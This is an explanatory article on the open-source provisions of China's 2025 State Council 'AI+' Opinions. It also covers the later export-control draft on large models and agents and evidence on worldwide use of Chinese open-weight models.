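# China's State Council "AI+" Opinions of 2025 and their open-source AI provisions

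## What is the document, and what does it say about open source?

China's "AI+" Opinions, in full the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, are a policy document of the State Council, China's cabinet. The document is State Council Document No. 11 of 2025, dated 21 August, and was published on 26 August. Its purpose is to spread artificial intelligence through the economy, public services and government itself by 2035, and most of the text concerns factories, farms, clinics, classrooms and offices. Only clause 11, which is one paragraph long, and part of a sentence in clause 6 deal with open source.

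Chinese companies publish the strongest AI models that anyone can download. In the document's short paragraph on open source, the cabinet set out what it wants from that practice.

### What force the Opinions have

"Opinions" (意见) are a standard type of Chinese government document that higher levels of government send to lower ones. When the State Council wants to bind companies and citizens directly, it can instead issue an administrative regulation, which may carry penalties. The State Council (2025) addressed these Opinions to the provincial governments and to its own ministries and commissions, not to companies or universities. It told the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, to coordinate the work, and it left each region and department to adapt it to local conditions. The text creates no offences, fines or rights enforceable in court.

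Officials still have to respond, usually with their own plans. Chongqing's municipal government office (2025) cited Document No. 11 in the opening line of its *"AI+" Action Plan* and set a faster timetable than the national one. The education ministry's 2026 *"AI + Education" Action Plan* for schools and universities, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also names the Opinions as part of its basis. CSET's translation of the Opinions is the one quoted below. The news and analysis site OODA Loop, in *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, calls the document a "whole-of-society mobilization directive". That seems right for officials but too strong for companies, which mostly encounter the Opinions indirectly, for example when a city invites bids for projects.

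One such invitation, from Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2025), divides the contents into six key actions and eight supporting capabilities. The actions cover the fields in which AI should spread: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The capabilities are the means: better models, data, computing power, conditions for building applications, open source, talent, laws and funding, and safety. The 14 clauses follow that order, and open source, one of the means, is clause 11.

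The headline targets concern adoption. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council set no figure for 2035, stating only that China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". It did not define the penetration rate, which could be a share of people, firms or devices, so whether China reaches 70% will depend a good deal on who measures the rate and how.

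### Open source, open weights and API access

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data and change how it behaves, including what it refuses to do. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download.

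In the strict sense, open source means that the developer releases everything another team would need to study, change and rebuild the system, including the training code and data. Few developers of large models do this. Most that call a model open source publish the weights, some code to run them and a technical paper.

The alternative to both is access through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can log requests, block customers, change the model or switch it off. Once a developer releases weights, it cannot do any of this with copies that other people hold.

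Chinese policy documents use one word, 开源 (literally "open source"), for both strict open source and open weights. Long, Wang and colleagues already defined it broadly in *International Experience of Open-Source Development and Its Lessons for China* (2021), as a way of developing and distributing technology in which people share source code, design documents or other creative content under an open licence. Model weights fit under "other creative content". So when the Opinions promote 开源, a company that publishes only its weights can reasonably claim to be doing what the State Council wants.

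### Where the policy came from

The "+" in the name goes back to "Internet+", an initiative the State Council launched in 2015 to push the web into older industries. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *"AI+" Initiative*, presents the new programme as its successor.

Open source entered AI policy in 2017, when the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan listed "open source and openness" (开源开放) among its basic principles. In April 2018, the Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* set out how universities should help carry out the 2017 plan. In software policy, the industry ministry's *"14th Five-Year" Plan for Software and Information Technology Services*, which covers 2021 to 2025, has a heading on how open source is reshaping software development.

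Chinese specialists, meanwhile, thought China was far more a user of open source than a leader in it. In *Open-Source Education*, a report from a China Computer Federation meeting, Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2024) complained of a large shortage of trained people and a lack of influential Chinese open-source software.

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 under a permissive licence, and the model drew worldwide attention. Within weeks, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek as the starting point for national policy proposals in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*. They worked at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so such proposals were circulating inside the state's research system about half a year before the Opinions. They called DeepSeek's models open source,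 although the company had not published its training data.

In July 2025 the government presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The plan described AI as a possible international public good and supported cross-border open-source communities. The Opinions followed a month later with very similar language. DeepSeek's success probably explains why open source got its own clause and why that clause begins with models, but it cannot explain the whole policy, because the open-source principle was already eight years old.

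### Clause 11, sentence by sentence

Clause 11 has four sentences in the Chinese text that the State Council (国务院, 2025) published, and the verbs carry much of the meaning.

In the first, the State Council supports (支持) building open-source AI communities, promotes the 汇聚开放 of models, tools and datasets, and wants to cultivate good open-source projects. A community here means the people who maintain shared work together, and often the website where they keep it. CSET translates 汇聚开放 as "gathering together and openness", which is accurate but clumsy. The phrase covers both collecting scattered models and data in common places and opening them. Companies could open their models without gathering them, by posting files on whatever site they liked, including Hugging Face in the United States. The wish to gather them suggests that the State Council also cares where the files are.

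The second sentence calls for mechanisms to evaluate open-source contributions and provide incentives for them. It also includes the provision on universities, discussed separately below. It names no agency to build these mechanisms and gives no date. It also doesn't define "contribution," which could mean a line of code, a dataset, a translated manual or an entire model.

The third sentence of the clause is the only one addressed to companies. It supports companies, universities and research institutes in exploring "new models" for applying open source. "Models" here translates 模式, a pattern or way of working, not 模型, the word for an AI model. The State Council wants people to try out new ways of using open-source technology that are cheap and widely available, but it is not urging anyone to release new AI models.

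According to the last sentence, China should speed up the building of an open-source technology system that is open to the world, and develop projects and tools with international influence. Wu Yanjun, who directs the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and co-wrote the 2025 proposals, is concerned that more and more Chinese developers contribute to open source while China's influence over the core projects has hardly grown (Zhao 2026, *Students Become "Mentors"*). He calls components that no Chinese developer helps to maintain "dark spots", because a foreign government could use China's dependence on them as leverage. On that reading, international influence is partly a way to secure China's software supply.

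Clause 6, on global cooperation, calls for treating AI as an "international public good that benefits humanity", making AI technologies "open-source and accessible" (开源可及), and helping countries of the Global South. In economics, nobody can be kept from using a public good, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Freely downloadable weights nearly fit this definition, apart from the cost of the computers that run them, but API access does not, because the seller can refuse customers. Chinese diplomats use the phrase more loosely, for almost anything China offers the world. Clause 6 doesn't entitle any foreign country to a particular model, or stop the Chinese government from restricting exports. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed new export controls on AI technologies.

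### Credit for students and recognition for staff

The most concrete part of clause 11 concerns universities. The State Council encourages (鼓励) but does not require them to count open-source contributions when they certify students' credits towards a degree (学分认证) and recognize faculty achievements (教师成果认定).

Recognition determines whether a piece of work counts as an achievement, but universities decide how much it counts towards promotion in a separate review of professional titles (职称评审), which clause 11 does not mention. A university could therefore recognise a widely used software library as an achievement while its promotion committee continued to give the library no weight.

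Clause 12, on talent, does not mention open source, though it would have been the natural place to close this gap. It calls for a "diversified evaluation system" suited to the work of AI specialists, and for more room for young people. A university could carry out the clause in full without considering anyone's shared code.

Such a rule would run up against the weight given to papers. Zhang Duanhong (2026), deputy director of Tongji University's institute of higher education, writes in *How Faculty Evaluation Can Move from "Papers Only" to Contribution* that articles in top journals and national research projects often still help most with promotion, talent selection and the allocation of resources. This is despite years of official campaigns against judging people by papers alone. In the latest, in October 2025, the education ministry and five other departments called for longer evaluation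 periods for young academics and less reliance on counts of papers and titles, according to Beijing Institute of Technology's *Faculty Development Newsletter* (2026).

Some institutions pay a set rate for each item. In March 2026 the academic committee of Hunan Open University (2026) approved rewards of 50 yuan a point for papers, books, prizes, applied results, creative works and research platforms. To earn points for a patent, staff must also show receipts for four years of renewal fees, presumably because people had been filing patents for the points and letting them lapse. An open-source project might count as an applied result, but the list does not name it.

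Students face similar lists. Some undergraduates enter a master's course on their university's recommendation, without sitting the national entrance examination. Extra points can decide who gets a place. Beijing Jiaotong University's *Supplementary Note on Recognising the Research and Innovation Module* (2026) lists innovation projects, contests, papers and patents as evidence for these points. A panel of at least three experts checks the material, students defend it in public, and the university records the session. For joint work, the supervisor must sign a letter stating what the student did.

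So a student who spends a term repairing a database used by thousands of companies has produced nothing on such a list, and a lecturer who maintains that database has less time to write papers. Formal credit would change these incentives. Zhang says able academics may spend their best ten years on papers that are "qualified but unimportant". Open-source work also has an advantage over a joint paper, because the project's history normally records who made each change and who reviewed it. Beijing Jiaotong has to collect similar evidence by letter.

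But counting contributions badly would also do harm. A merged change may correct a spelling mistake or rewrite the core of a program. Zhao describes what people at the Institute of Software call "stampede" open source, in which everyone crowds into whichever project is fashionable and duplicates work. Rewarding people for the number of changes they make would encourage this. Zhang similarly argues that a university that counts the value of contracts instead of the number of papers is still using a crude measure.

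A university that wanted to act on clause 11 could build on better measures that existed before the Opinions. An electronics standards association published an assessment model for open-source contributors (中国电子工业标准化技术协会, 2023). *OpenRank contribution evaluation method and empirical study in open-source course* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed grading students with an algorithm that uses the network of collaboration between developers, not just a count of changes.

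There is little public evidence that any Chinese university has adopted a general rule granting students credits, or staff recognition, for open-source contributions, though departments may have rules that the press never reports. The nearest case is Hangzhou Dianzi University. According to *An Open-Source Contest Reflects Changes in University AI Training* (Xia, 2026), the university counts one open-source AI contest towards students' research points and treats a top-three finish like a first prize in a leading national competition. More than 100 of its teams entered and four reached the final, so the incentive evidently works on students. But the rule rewards placing in a contest, which Chinese universities have long known how to count, and would give nothing for steady work on somebody else's project.

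Students at Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT) took part in a teaching project with Baidu's PaddlePaddle, a software framework for building AI models. *BIT's case study selected for 2025 Open Source Education Collection* (2025) reports that they had 282 pull requests merged, meaning that the project's maintainers accepted the changes they proposed. This is good evidence that students can do open-source work to a professional standard, but it does not show that the university has a university-wide rule on credit.

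Informal recognition of open-source work may have gone further. Open Source Summer, a programme run by the Institute of Software, pairs students with mentors from open-source projects. According to Zhao, by 2025 it had drawn 12,257 students from 1,026 universities in China and abroad, and they had solved 2,794 practical problems. One participant, a third-year student at Southwest Minzu University, told Zhao that the experience helped a lot in interviews for further study. Zhao adds that students from ordinary colleges have used it to get into famous universities and large technology firms. Interviewers seem to value this work already, even where the points tables leave it out. However, the programme was in preparation by 2019, so it did not originate with clause 11.

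The government appears to consider the matter unfinished. In September 2026 the industry ministry issued a plan for the software sector that supports universities, research institutes and companies in counting open-source contributions in research evaluation and talent recognition, according to East Money's *Industry Ministry Supports Counting Open-Source Contributions in Research Evaluation and Talent Recognition* (2026). "Research evaluation" is closer to promotion than the wording of clause 11 was. But the plan still only "supports" the practice, and most universities answer to the education ministry or a province rather than the industry ministry.

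### What the text leaves out

The Opinions do not require any company to release a model. DeepSeek or Alibaba could stop publishing weights without breaching them. The word for weights (权重) does not appear in the text, which also names no licence and sets no minimum for what a release must include to count as open source. A company can offer its best model only through an API, publish a smaller one and still comply with clause 11.

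The State Council also set no level of capability above which a developer should test a model before releasing it, restrict who may download it or withhold the weights. The obvious place for such a limit would be clause 14, on 安全 (a word that covers both safety and security). That clause deals with opaque "black-box" models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias, and it calls for forward-looking assessment, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It also endorses "categorized and graded management", which would let regulators treat some systems more strictly than others. But it does not mention open source, and the open-source provisions in clause 11 do not mention safety.

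The Opinions don't tell ministries which clause takes priority when a model is both useful to share and dangerous to release. Monitoring and emergency response are fairly easy to picture for a service that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can see a problem and shut the service down. Once other people have copied the weights, neither the company nor the regulator can do that.

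## What has the government done since to promote open release, and to limit it?

After August 2025, ministries and local governments included open source in several more plans. In January 2026 the industry ministry and seven other departments issued "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, which aim for a world-leading open-source ecosystem by 2027. The education ministry's "AI + Education" plan, Chongqing's "AI+" plan and the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, also promote open source. Under these plans, as under the Opinions, companies can keep their model weights private, though those that do may miss out on some of the support.

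According to the industry ministry's 2026 figures, the national AI open-source community, a shared platform for publishing and finding models, has over 11 million users and hosts over 70,000 models. In Clause 11 of the Opinions, the State Council asked for models to be both gathered and opened, and these numbers mostly measure the gathering. They don't show how many users return, how many live abroad, or how many of the models anyone runs. Most of the 70,000 are presumably adapted or compressed versions of a much smaller number of originals, since few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch.

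The ministry also counts more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, a figure People's Daily (2026) put in the headline of *Domestic Large Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem*. This is better evidence of reach, but it isn't a count of people, since automated systems may download the same file again each time they set up a new server.

### From the summer talks to the October draft

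In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed possible limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models with large technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks also covered unreleased models. Reuters mentioned them again in October in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. Limits on access could have covered paid online services as well as downloads, and so reduced the companies' foreign revenue.

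At the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and said that AI must remain controllable. Ministries can quote the speech to support either more open releases or a licence requirement.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on the day of the speech and published its weights and a technical report ten days later. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, celebrated K3 as the open-source model with the most parameters in the world. Officials would hardly have allowed the release or the praise if they had decided to keep the best models in China.

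The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published the formal proposal in Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. The announcement proposes additions to China's export catalogue, which were open for public comment until 15 November. It also requires companies to register certain exports in the meantime, a duty that took effect on publication. Much of the early confusion came from conflating the proposed additions with the registration requirement.

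### What the draft would control

The export catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which require an export licence. The ministries want to add 40 technologies, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The 23 that concern AI fall under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

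The export ban covers a fairly narrow set of AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs. The ministry's leading example is technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

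In Chinese, the first of these entries refers to "core data" (核心数据), a term from the Data Security Law of 2021. It means data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A model of any size trained on "important data" (重要数据), a wider and less sensitive category, would be restricted instead. Sector regulators and local governments draw up the lists of important data. A company that trained on a very large collection of Chinese text might find it hard to prove that it had used no important data.

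Most developers will care more about the size and performance of their models. Rong Zhihui (2026), writing in the magazine South Wind Window, sets out three tests for the core technology of large models. Meeting any one of them puts a model in the restricted class:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs, in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights
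- capability at a "globally leading level", meaning a rank in the world's top ten

The compute and parameter tests can give different answers, because many large models are now sparse. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, the network is divided into many parts and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. The parameters that work on a given token are called active. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So

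training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A hypothetical model with slightly over 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would require about 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is roughly an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted because it meets the parameter test.

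A dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token, can exceed the compute threshold but not the parameter threshold. With 500 billion parameters and the same 40 trillion tokens, it would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations but have only a quarter of the parameters needed to reach the parameter threshold. Using both thresholds therefore catches designs that either alone would miss, but it leaves developers some room to stay just under both.

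The ranking test closes part of that gap, but it is the hardest to apply. Neither Rong's account nor the ministry's public explanation identifies which ranking counts, and public leaderboards often disagree. A model's rank also depends on its competitors, so an unchanged model could leave the restricted class because ten better ones came out. To know whether it needs a licence to publish a new model, a company has to judge the model's rank before outsiders can test it.

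Kimi K3 meets the draft's definition of a restricted technology on parameter count alone. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, July 2026), well over the threshold. But the draft excludes technology that is already public, and Moonshot had published K3's weights almost three months before the announcement, so anyone may still download the model.

Rong applied the tests to three other well-known models too.

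| Model | Parameters | A test it meets | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Parameters | Published weights are outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Open version is outside the controls |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | Published weights are outside the controls |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Restricted, because Baidu has kept it closed |

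According to Rong, the draft restricts agent technology that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose among at least 200 outside tools, in each case with set rates of accuracy or success. Rong expects that agent software from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) could fall under these restrictions if the companies transfer it abroad or install it on servers there. The draft also restricts some chip designs and technologies for computing clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that train large models.

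### Publishing, selling and serving a restricted model

In practice, the effect of the restrictions depends on how a model reaches foreigners. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in answers published with the announcement that the basic criterion is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it.

If a foreign customer uses the model through an API, an app or a website, the weights stay with the developer and the ministry does not count this as exporting the model. The controls also exclude software subscriptions and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. The device exemption fits the criterion less well, since the product includes some weights. Presumably the ministry considers small versions too weak to matter.

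Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export. The Chinese company can use an automatic licence if the servers belong to its own overseas cloud, but would normally need an ordinary licence to hand the weights to a foreign customer to run. Under China's rules on technology trade, the exporter applies for a letter of intent before it may begin substantive negotiations, and officials have up to 30 working days to decide. After signing the contract, the exporter applies for the licence itself.

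The controls on open release are much lighter. The spokesperson said that making AI technology open source would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences, so that companies could "basically" export as soon as they file (即报即出). Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar* (2026) reported that models already released are outside the controls and that future releases can receive the automatic licence.

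The ministries describe the exempt technology as having entered the "public domain" (公共领域) through open-source release, academic papers or other means. Here the term means that the technology is publicly available, not that its copyright has lapsed. The owner of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, still licenses it, on permissive terms. Read literally, the exemption covers only what a company has published. A lab that has posted its weights but kept its training methods secret could still need a licence to sell those methods abroad, if they are on the list.

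Under these rules, a Chinese company could give a restricted model to the whole world after a quick filing, but would need a much slower review to sell the same weights privately to one company in Singapore. If the main worry were that dangerous capabilities might spread, open release should face the slower review. The rules make more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from acquiring technology that the rest of the world, China included, can't use. The spokesperson did cite preventing "improper diffusion" as a reason for the controls, and the outright ban on malicious-code technology fits that reason, but the automatic licence for open release fits it less well.

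The ministry promised to further ease technology exports needed for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025. This fits the government's diplomacy and would put into practice some of the Opinions' language about a public good and the Global South, though it implies that exports to non-members may be harder.

### The registration duty already in force

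Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the bans and licences in the draft are only proposals, but companies must register before exporting any technology on the draft list by entering the details on a commerce ministry website. This also applies to exports that were under way on 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, though the ministry says they can ask for advice.

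The commerce ministry named three kinds of export that need registration: selling ownership of the technology to someone abroad, licensing technology from China for use abroad, and a change that brings the technology's owner or controller under foreign control. The ministry can add others by notice.

The rule on changes of control looks like a response to Meta's attempt to buy the company behind Manus, a Chinese-developed agent. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy it for 2 to 2.5 billion US dollars. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was off. Rong sees the affair as an important reason for the new controls. Under the registration rule, the ministry should learn of such a deal in advance.

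Open release is not named on the list, but it probably counts as licensing for use abroad, because an open licence allows anyone in any country to use the model. The form, however, was plainly designed for ordinary sales. It has fields for the recipient, the country or region, the intended use and the expected price. Someone who posts weights on a public website can't know who the recipients will be and doesn't charge them.

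At least two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, seem to have registered. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that they had done so and had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The post is better evidence of how Beijing wants people to see the system than of exactly what the two companies received.

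Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models for well over a year by then, both online and as downloads. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, accordingly describes the change as greater oversight of technology transfers, with online access left as it was. Under Announcement No. 48, companies submit information, but there is no step at which an official approves it. Still, if "obtained" means that registration gives a company rights, a company that has not registered presumably lacks them, and what the ministry calls registration already works somewhat like a permit.

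Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is another early test of the new rules. Moonshot had published the model's full weights by 21 November, and People's Daily called it the largest open-source model in the world. That would make it at least about as large as K3, so it is almost certainly over the 2-trillion line. The newspaper described the release as recent, so it probably came after the registration duty began. Whether Moonshot registered is not public, but the rules did not prevent the open release of a very large model.

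### A formality or a switch

Chinese officials and most of the experts quoted in state media present the licence as a formality, and a fair amount of evidence supports that view. The ministry consulted the main companies before publishing the draft and left online services out of it, so the proposal is milder than the limits on access that Reuters reported in July. Cui Fan, a trade professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that other major economies also manage exports of important technologies. A filing that takes a few days is a small burden for a company that has spent months training a model. A licence might even help, since a lab that has one has less reason to fear that officials will object after a release.

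The other reading is that Beijing has created a power to block open releases but is allowing them for now. Before October, a company could publish weights without telling the commerce ministry. Under the draft, a developer of a restricted model would first need a document from the ministry, which could delay issuing it. China's foreign trade law already requires officials to grant automatic licences on application for some freely traded goods, but officials normally have discretion to refuse licences for restricted technologies. The ministry has promised that companies can "basically" export on filing, but it is unclear whether it would be obliged to approve the export. The spokesperson also said that the catalogue would be adjusted as technology develops, as an assurance that outdated items would be removed. The same procedure can also add new items or withdraw conveniences for exporters.

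China has used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the same two ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted class. They did not name ByteDance, but a sale that included TikTok's algorithm then needed Beijing's permission.

The two readings are compatible. Most likely, the licence is a formality today, but the government could later use it to block open releases. The government currently gains a lot from open release, so it has little reason to refuse. It might change its mind if a model were much stronger than the current ones, particularly at cyberattacks, or if it decided that foreign competitors gain more from Chinese weights than China does.

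If that happened, outsiders might not notice at first. An official could advise a company not to apply, and the company could offer its new model only through an API, which the draft permits and which many companies would choose for commercial reasons anyway. The switch would also work only on unpublished models, so it would come too late for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

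## Does open release help China compete?

Training a leading model uses thousands of scarce chips for months. If the company then publishes the weights, anyone, including its competitors, can host the model and sell access to it, usually without paying the company. Many of China's leading labs still publish their weights. Their reasons vary by firm, and some are more convincing than others.

### Why give a model away

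Open release can bring attention to an unknown company. DeepSeek was a low-profile offshoot of a hedge fund before its releases of December 2024 and January 2025 made it famous. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's success showed other Chinese start-ups how open release could help them attract investment and talent. Researchers at the labs also want credibility with their peers abroad, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). It is hard to tell how much of the investment was due to openness and how much to the quality of the models. Moonshot, for example, raised money from Tencent in 2024, when its models were still mostly closed.

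Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, and its free Qwen models attract developers, some of whom then rent its servers to run them. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the company promotes Qwen this way to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa. Cloud revenue is a plausible motive for open release, but there is little public evidence of how much Qwen brings in, and developers can run Qwen just as well on an American cloud. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and work with other companies' clouds. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies.

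A shortage of chips may also encourage Chinese labs to release their models openly. US export controls limit how many good chips they can buy, and a chip that is answering users' questions can't train the next model at the same time. Publishing the weights moves much of the work of serving users onto other people's hardware. DeepSeek's decision to charge more at peak hours from 17 August 2026 fits this explanation, since a company short of capacity would do the same. Huxiu's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026), an article on the price rise, instead treats it as a test of whether customers would stay. Scarcity can't fully explain open release, though, because Alibaba has far more computing power than the start-ups and has released more than 460 models.

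### How much is owed to the state

Chinese companies were moving towards open release before the State Council issued the Opinions, so the document probably deserves little credit for the shift. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. Moonshot also turned towards open release between February and July of that year, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. Competition with DeepSeek better explains the changes at Baidu and Moonshot.

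According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese language models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. The State Council published the Opinions about a month later.

The state did help indirectly. Meinhardt and colleagues found little or no direct support for DeepSeek, but they credit the government with training a large pool of engineers, funding research and helping to build computing infrastructure. Beijing had also backed Chinese code-sharing sites and AI software frameworks for years, partly because it feared Washington would restrict foreign ones, according to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. Officials also allowed the releases, which they could have stopped. Policy therefore made open release easier and safer for companies, but they seem to have started it for their own reasons. It is unclear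 whether the Opinions later sped up open release, because adoption was already growing quickly.

### Who uses the models

The usual measure of adoption is downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million.

In August Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. A day earlier, Hugging Face had reported 2.045 billion for the year so far, as The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* pointed out. Google had 418 million and Meta 227 million, so Qwen leads comfortably on either figure.

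Hugging Face counts every web request for a model's files, so automated downloads inflate its figures as they do the industry ministry's. But a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds only one download. The figures also leave out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. They are a poor guide to how much the famous models are used, because about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

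Derivatives are better evidence of commitment because somebody has to adapt a model to make one. Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, about half the number Alibaba gives. However, many people never publish what they build, and some published derivatives are only compressed copies.

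Neither measure shows how much the models are used. The best public source for that is OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models and counts the tokens. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, of which Chinese models processed 111 trillion, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The national totals appear to cover only the top-ranked models, so the true share is probably higher. Eastmoney's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026) reports that the brokerage CLSA put the share at about 65% for September.

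American companies are also using Chinese models more. In the year before February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 11% of the tokens that US companies used through OpenRouter. From February to July, the share was above 30% every week and reached 46%, according to CNBC figures quoted by Human Progress. By August it was 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

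But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models and watch prices. Its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which overstates the Chinese share, and everyone who runs open weights on their own machines, which understates it. The data also include Chinese models whose weights aren't public. So 53% is the Chinese share of one marketplace, and the Chinese share of AI use worldwide could be very different.

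### How good, and how cheap

Fortune (2026) judged in August that the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by months rather than years, with the American lead mainly in the hardest reasoning, long agent tasks and demanding business work. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on leading benchmarks, according to Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post, and users praised it as reliable enough for daily coding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 impressed investors enough to briefly unsettle AI and chip stocks. Alibaba called Qwen3.8 the second-best model in the world but offered no proof, according to The Next Web.

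These comparisons may overstate how well the Chinese models perform. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes a model useful, and developers often report their own scores. Both sides have also released newer models since the summer, so the gap could have widened or narrowed.

Chinese open models usually save users 60% to 90%, according to OpenRouter's analysts. Fortune puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about a twelfth of the price of GPT-5.5. The smaller V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens against $5.00 for GPT-5.5, but that compares a light model with a flagship. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

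Jon Gordner, co-founder of the software company Comment.io, told Michigan Public that saving a few dollars on a cheaper model was not worth weeks of fixing its errors (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). He added that American labs currently sell subscriptions at a large discount, and that he would look at Chinese models when the discounts end.

Many developers use both Chinese and American models. Huxiu describes one in Dallas who spends about $700 a month on AI. He pays $200 for Chinese models, which do roughly 90% of his tasks, and $500 for Claude and ChatGPT, which he uses for planning and checking.

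### Where the money goes

The wider market shows a similar pattern. CLSA estimates that Chinese models accounted for 65% of OpenRouter's tokens in September but only 30% of the spending. By that estimate, a token from a Chinese model cost a little under a quarter as much as a token from any other. At that month's rate, users were spending about $450 million a year on Chinese models through OpenRouter, shared among all the labs and the companies hosting their models. On Vercel, an American cloud platform for developers, open-weight models from all countries accounted for 29% of tokens in June but less than 4% of the spending.

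Open release adds to the labs' commercial difficulties, because a cloud company that hosts the weights keeps the customer. According to Huxiu, MiniMax earns 73% of its revenue abroad and still loses a lot of money. Moonshot is trying to sell its API directly to foreign users. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes how pricing strategies have started to diverge, with at least one Chinese lab charging frontier prices for frontier capability.

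This pressure may give companies a reason to keep their best models closed, and Baidu has closed ERNIE 5.0 after opening ERNIE 4.5. But Moonshot still publishes its largest models, and DeepSeek published V4-Pro. Alibaba has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, which would bring in some revenue while keeping the weights downloadable. Most labs seem more likely to do this than to close their models completely.

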